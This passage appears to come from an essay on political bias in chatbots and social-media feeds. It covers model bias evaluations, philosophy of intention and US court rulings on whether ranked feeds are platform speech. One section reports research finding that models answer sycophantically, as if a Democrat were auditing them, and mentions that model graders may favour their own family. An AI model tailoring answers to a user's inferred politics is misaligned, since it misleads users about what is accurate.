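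Anthropic used Claude to grade the political even-handedness of Claude and other companies' models, which invites suspicion. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes research in which language models assessing job applications systematically favoured those written by a model from their own family. Anthropic's figures show little sign of this, since Claude placed two competitors slightly ahead of itself. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the two models graded consistently, but they would also agree if they shared a political blind spot. They differed most over Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

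*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat international conflicts, used a stricter check by hiding the countries' names from the grader. The scores hardly changed. Hiding names would help less in a test about abortion, because the argument itself shows which side it supports.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, one question was neutral and four had a mild or strong slant to the left or right. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers from its models than strongly worded conservative ones.

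OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers may be much higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

### What independent tests find

A chatbot can help both political sides equally well and still lean to one side in the opinions it expresses. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight chatbots through role-playing conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left, with scores between 19 and 39, including a Claude model at about 25. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older surveys found a similar lean, including one cited in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) that tested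 leading models on 2,500 political statements. It found all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral.

Models from rival companies with different owners therefore have a similar political lean, which makes the politics of any one company's staff a less likely explanation. Other possible explanations are shared training text, similar labellers and a common outlook across the industry.

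Part of the lean may be sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that match the user's apparent views. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans when the prompt revealed nothing about the user. When the researchers asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This suggests that the models responded as if a Democrat were giving them the questionnaire. They do lean Democratic under those conditions, but that result is a poor guide to what a chatbot tells a user who sounds like a Republican.

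### How far a lean can be corrected, and towards what

Developers can change how a chatbot talks about politics. Anthropic says standing instructions make a substantial difference, and OpenAI reduced its own bias scores between one generation of models and the next. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall in which a small prompt change made many models seem more neutral and trustworthy to users. But Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simply instructing models to be unbiased had little effect on how they took sides between countries in historical disputes.

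Each of these corrections has a different goal. Anthropic wants equal treatment of opposing requests, and OpenAI wants answers free of the five faults. Hall's approach defines neutrality by what users perceive, so a chatbot would become more neutral if more people thought it was, and an accurate answer that annoyed one party would count as slanted. Buyl and colleagues reject the search for a neutral point because they think every culture defines neutrality differently. They would rather have many models with openly different outlooks.

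Even a single company's guidelines can be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate, and also to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On a question such as whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, someone has to decide whether economists agree enough for Claude to give one answer. A left-leaning and a right-leaning employee might decide differently, and each could claim to be following the guidelines.

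## When a political outcome can be called intended

An employee might interpret a chatbot's guidelines in a way that favours one party. Whether the employee intends to bias the chatbot depends on what they are trying to do, which the chatbot's answers don't reveal. Philosophers and lawyers drew the relevant distinctions about intention long before ranking systems existed, often for cases of killing, but they apply to feeds with little change.

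### Aiming at a result and expecting it

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Her main example is a man who pumps water into a house's tank after someone has poisoned the supply. In one action he moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people inside. If he wants them dead, he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. The pump also makes a clicking noise. If someone asks why he is making it, he will probably say that he hadn't noticed or doesn't care.

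Anscombe also considers a man who knows the water is poisoned but pumps it only because that is his job. By her criteria, he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally. That hardly excuses him, and his word alone doesn't prove that the job is his only reason. If he also pumped without pay on his day off, his wages would not explain why.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted every foreseen consequence as intended, so by his definition a company that sees a political tilt in its tests and launches anyway intends the tilt. Anscombe, who criticised Sidgwick, defined intention more narrowly, and under her definition the company may expect the tilt without intending it.

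The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, treats this difference as morally important. It permits an otherwise acceptable act that does foreseeable harm, provided that the harm is neither the goal nor a means to it, and that the good is large enough to justify the harm. The usual illustration compares a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, expecting civilians nearby to die, with one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. If all the civilians survived, only the attack on the factory could still have succeeded.

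The condition about means is awkward for companies that rank by engagement. Suppose a company gives replies more weight because it wants more of them, and knows that most of the additional replies will be insults. The insults are replies, so it is hard to call them a mere side effect. One way to decide is to ask whether the company would gladly switch to friendly replies if it could get the same number of them. If it would, it was only putting up with the insults.

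The company needs people to reply, but it doesn't need one side to reply more than the other. So even if it uses hostility to get replies, an advantage to one party can still be a side effect.

### One weight, four states of mind

In the invented feed, raising the reply weight from 1 to 4 lifted the first camp's attacks above local news but left the second camp's below it. The table gives four possible histories of that change. Changing a reply weight is not a crime, but for comparison the last column gives the nearest grade of guilt in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law.

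| The tilt was | What happened | Nearest legal grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | A manager chose 4 because it would help the first camp | Purpose |
| Foreseen | She wanted more replies, saw in a test that the first camp gained, and launched | Knowledge |
| Foreseeable | The company had reply rates for both camps, but nobody compared them | Negligence |
| Unforeseeable | Both camps replied equally at launch, and the first camp's habits changed a year later | None |

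The code and the feed that users eventually see are the same in all four histories. The Model Penal Code also has a grade called recklessness, for people who knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. A manager would be close to reckless if a colleague warned her that one political camp replied more and she launched without checking. Facebook's staff had a similar exchange about emoji reactions in 2017, though the warning concerned spam and clickbait.

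What a company knows, or should know, can change while the weight stays at 4. A tilt that nobody could have foreseen at launch becomes foreseeable once the company has a year of records, and known once an analyst measures it. Leaving the weight alone after that is a new decision, made with more knowledge than the original one. How much a company should have foreseen also depends on how hard the effect is to detect or predict. An analyst can compare two camps' reply rates in an afternoon if the posts already have party labels, but predicting how politicians will change the way they write posts over the next three years may be impossible.

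### Why people are quick to call harm intentional

People don't apply the word "intentional" consistently. *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (Joshua Knobe, 2003) showed this by questioning 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

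Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories. Knobe got similar results (77% and 30%) from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. Across both experiments, participants rated the blame the harmful character deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise the helpful one deserved at 1.4.

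Knobe took this to mean that moral judgement affects whether people see an action as intentional. Edouard Machery suggested another explanation in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008). He thinks people count a side effect as intentional when they see it as a drawback that someone accepted to get something else. In his experiment, which involved nothing immoral, most people said that a customer who wanted a large drink had intentionally paid an extra dollar for it, even though he said he didn't care about the price. Far fewer said that he had intentionally obtained the free cup that came with it.

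Either explanation would affect accusations against platforms. If a company foresees that a change will help Republicans and launches it to get more replies, Democrats will probably regard the tilt as a harm and call it intentional, while Republicans may think it fair or overdue and call it an accident. Knobe didn't test this, and his figures may not apply where people disagree so strongly about what counts as harm. Still, an accuser who says that a company "did it on purpose" may only have grounds to say that it knew and didn't stop. A useful question for such accusers is whether they think the company would have been disappointed if the tilt had not appeared.

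### An estimate with invented numbers

Probability can show how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind about intention. The rule uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

New odds = old odds × P(evidence | intended) ÷ P(evidence | not intended)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a platform's staff set out to help one party. An audit then finds that the platform's feed tilts towards that party. If nearly every large feed tilts one way or the other, and an accidental tilt is equally likely to go either way, about half of feeds without an intended tilt would produce the same result. An intended tilt would almost always favour that party. The finding is therefore about twice as likely if the tilt was intended, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

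Now suppose a message comes to light in which a manager tells staff to launch the change because it helps the party. Assume the chance of finding such a message is 50% if the tilt was intended and 1% if it wasn't, since people joke, boast and misread one another. The message is then 50 times as likely if the tilt was intended, so the odds that it was intended become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%.

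| Starting estimate | After the audit | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |

The audit gives sceptics no reason to change their minds, so people who started far apart still disagree. The message brings their views much closer together. A second audit of the same feed would add very little, because it would mostly confirm a tilt that everyone already accepts. A video of executives looking unhappy about an election result might be 1.2 times as likely if the tilt was intended than if it wasn't, since plenty of companies with such executives don't tilt their products. The video would raise the probability of intention from 18% to about 21%.

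A failed search is also evidence. If investigators read the company's files and found no such message, that result would be 50% likely if the outcome was intended and 99% likely if it was not, which would bring the 18% back to about 10%. But this applies only if someone has looked, and for most platforms nobody outside the company has.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest.

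| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The system tilts | Users' habits, the supply of posts, weights that apply to everyone |
| Code | Someone wrote a rule | The rule has another purpose |
| Test results that staff saw before launch | They foresaw the tilt | They launched for another reason |
| Keeping a known effect | They accepted the tilt | Removing it would have cost something else they wanted |
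| A message stating a purpose | Someone aimed at the tilt | A joke, or a writer with no say in the decision |

This order has exceptions. Code that multiplied one named politician's scores by 1,000 would be stronger evidence of intent than any number of test results. A message may be weak evidence if it comes from a junior employee guessing at the boss's motives.

Keeping a known effect is much stronger evidence of intention when removing it would sacrifice nothing else. Suppose a manager has to choose five times between two versions of a ranking that draw equal numbers of replies, one of which favours the first camp. If she didn't care about politics, the chance that she would pick the favourable version all five times is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If she wanted to help the first camp, she would almost certainly pick it every time. Five such choices are about 32 times more likely if she wanted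 to help the first camp than if she didn't care, which makes them nearly as strong evidence as the message. The calculation fails if the favourable version also had some other advantage each time, such as running faster.

Facebook's record contains only a weak version of this. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero turned out not to reduce activity on the platform, but staff didn't know that while they kept the weight in place, and the documents give other reasons for the delay.

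Judging companies only on what they intended or knew can also give them a reason not to test for political effects. If a company measures how each change affects the parties, it creates a record of what it foresaw. If it never measures this, it can truthfully say it didn't know.

### Responsibility when nobody aimed at the result

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be nobody to blame for what a machine does. We normally hold a machine's makers or operators responsible because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so its makers can no longer predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that if nobody has enough control over the machine, nobody can fairly be blamed, and society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

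X's Phoenix model fits part of this description, since no one at the company could say in advance which posts a given user will see tomorrow. Staff can still find out whether the feed favours a party by keeping the old weights for 1% of users and comparing the two groups, much as Twitter did in 2020. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll similarly argues that people can understand a system through its purpose, design and measured effects without being able to interpret every number inside it. Kroll calls it malpractice by whoever controls a system if they understand it too poorly for the job they give it. Such poor understanding is often also a choice. When Musk ordered staff to remove the party labels from Twitter's code, the company gave up one way of noticing whether the feed favoured a party.

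Kroll's reply works best for effects that appear quickly. A two-week test might show the first camp gaining 1%, and a year later the gain might be 15% because its politicians had learned to write posts that provoke replies. The test would not have revealed this, so Matthias is right that a gap can exist for a while, though it closes once the company could have measured the larger gain.

Even when a company does measure, the knowledge may not reach whoever makes the decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, who may not have known, or the whole organisation, which lets individuals avoid blame. He wanted to judge each official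 by what they contributed, knew and could have done differently.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, poor testing and missing safeguards. She lists other obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and companies claim to own their software while denying liability for what it does.

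Suppose that, at the company with the invented feed, an engineer changes the weight and sees only that replies have increased. An analyst sees that the first camp has gained but can't stop the launch. An executive approves the change after reading a summary that doesn't mention politics. Nobody both knows about the political effect and has the power to decide, so Kroll's "whoever controls the system" is hard to identify. Thompson's approach is more useful here. It implies that the analyst should have reported what she saw, the executive should have asked about political effects, and the engineer deserves little blame. Whoever decided that launch summaries don't need to include data on political effects may deserve more blame than any of them.

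In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written largely with autonomous weapons in mind, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for adequate control. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

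The invented feed fails both tests. It responds to the company's wish for replies, but it would not respond to a wish to keep either camp from gaining by accident. No one can trace the tilt to a person who understood it and had some influence over it. X's missing data on mutual follows was a milder failure of tracking, which staff fixed once they noticed it.

These conditions answer Matthias better than Kroll does, because they require a company to put someone in a position to be responsible before anything goes wrong. But a company could formally meet the tracing condition by appointing a head of political fairness and ignoring her. The conditions are also better for identifying missing control than misused control. A partisan owner who read every test and set the weights to help his own side would have a great deal of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could object that his feed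 ignores the moral reasons that matter, but they would then need an account of what fairness between parties demands, and parties disagree about that.

### Whether a ranking is its owner's speech

American courts have approached control differently, by asking whether a ranked feed expresses something or is merely a product. The distinction matters because the First Amendment limits how far the government can interfere with a company's speech. The US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas's governor had said the companies were trying to silence conservatives.

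The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that when Facebook and YouTube use their own standards to decide what to display, and in what order, "they are making expressive choices", and that a state can't override those choices to create a better ideological balance. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the decision didn't require this part of the opinion.

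In a footnote, the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards for content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects the result, even if software does nearly all the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked what happens if owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful posts, leaving a language model to decide what is hateful.

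By Barrett's reasoning, the experiment that moved hostile posts down people's feeds is closer to the protected case, because researchers wrote an eight-part definition of hostility and the language model only applied it. A company that gave the model only the word "hateful" would leave much more of the decision to it.

Under *Moody*, proof that an owner deliberately favours one party would damage his reputation but help him in court against a law that demands balance, because a deliberate preference is the clearest case of expression. Accidental bias from users' replies might not be protected. Other laws, such as the campaign finance rules that Republicans invoked against Gmail, could still apply to deliberate bias.

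### Rulings since *Moody*

Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court used it against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (Shwartz, 2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died imitating a dangerous "challenge" that it had recommended to her. A lower court had dismissed the case under section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Judge Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under section 230, which doesn't protect companies from claims about their own speech. She noted that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

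Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that the phrase "first-party speech" appears nowhere in the *Moody* majority opinion or concurrences, which were about compiling other people's speech. The objection is serious because section 230's own definitions cover software that picks and chooses content. A newspaper may express itself by choosing which letters to print without making the letters its own speech. Tom McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) argues that the court reached the correct result about section 230 through doubtful reasoning.

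Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the outcome, would base liability on knowledge instead. According to the complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children, and that several had died. Matey would let TikTok keep its protection for merely hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them. Under his approach, a company can be liable for a side effect it knows about, whether or not the feed counts as its own speech.

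In California, Google, Meta and TikTok have relied on *Moody* to challenge SB 976, a 2024 state law that bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. The companies argued that such feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Judge Davila rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* on 5 August 2026, calling the feeds "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies replied that employees make many of the decisions, including whether to maximise engagement, but this did not persuade him.

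Davila's mirror metaphor describes feeds inaccurately, because the order of posts also depends on the weights. But he was deciding whether the companies were expressing something, and a company can choose a weight deliberately without expressing anything by it. One can therefore reject his metaphor and still accept his ruling. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, accepts neither, and sees the ruling as a setback for the platforms' rights and for minors' access to lawful posts they enjoy.

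Courts currently disagree about whether TikTok's feed is the company's own speech. The Philadelphia court that decided *Anderson* treats it as such, while Davila's court in San Jose treats it as a reflection of users' preferences. The disagreement is partly about facts. In *Anderson*, TikTok conceded that the complaint described an algorithm just like those in *Moody*, one that did not respond solely to users' behaviour. Davila instead relied on the companies' descriptions of their feeds and concluded that they were "merely relying on predictive modelling". In an earlier round of the California litigation, a federal appeals court had described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences, and said that courts would have to place each platform's feed individually.

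Judges elsewhere have left the question open or avoided it. Legal Newsline's *Judge orders fight over Fla. social media law to go to trial* reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to decide the Florida half of *Moody* without a trial, which he set for 8 September. Florida argued that the First Amendment doesn't apply because the platforms choose posts mostly with algorithms designed to maximise viewing. In October 2026 an appeals court let Florida enforce a different law, which bars children under 14 from having social media accounts. CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14* reports that the court accepted that this law implicates the First Amendment, but thought the law probably applies regardless of content. Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026) explains that the law defines platforms partly by their features. A state that regulates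 features may not need to settle whether a ranking is speech.

### Claiming the feed and disclaiming its results

In another 2024 case, quoted by Shwartz, Thomas complained that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites" when that brings constitutional protection, but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable. The companies still make both arguments. In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued over a newer California law, AB 1709, which restricts recommended content for children under 16. They relied on both the First Amendment and section 230, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

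The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. Congress passed section 230 after a court had held that an online service could be liable for users' defamatory posts, so a company can call its choice of what to display its own and still deny that it wrote the posts. The law may still give companies less protection than the two claims together would. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, a note by lawyers on Davila's ruling, suggests that a feed that only mirrors its users should at least keep its protection under section 230, but that features that add to users' posts or generate new material could lose both protections. The day after Davila's ruling, a New Mexico court ruled that section 230 doesn't cover Meta's algorithms and engagement features. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that a federal appeals court said later that month that section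 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't prevent a company from being sued.

Davila's ruling is on appeal, and the Los Angeles Times expects arguments in the spring of 2027. Whatever the courts decide about speech, the companies' filings are useful evidence about how far they control their feeds. Meta argues in its complaint against AB 1709 that the law would override its "editorial judgment about how to curate and display these billions of posts". That claim is hard to reconcile with the usual defence that users' behaviour determines what a feed shows, though it is not an admission of political intent.
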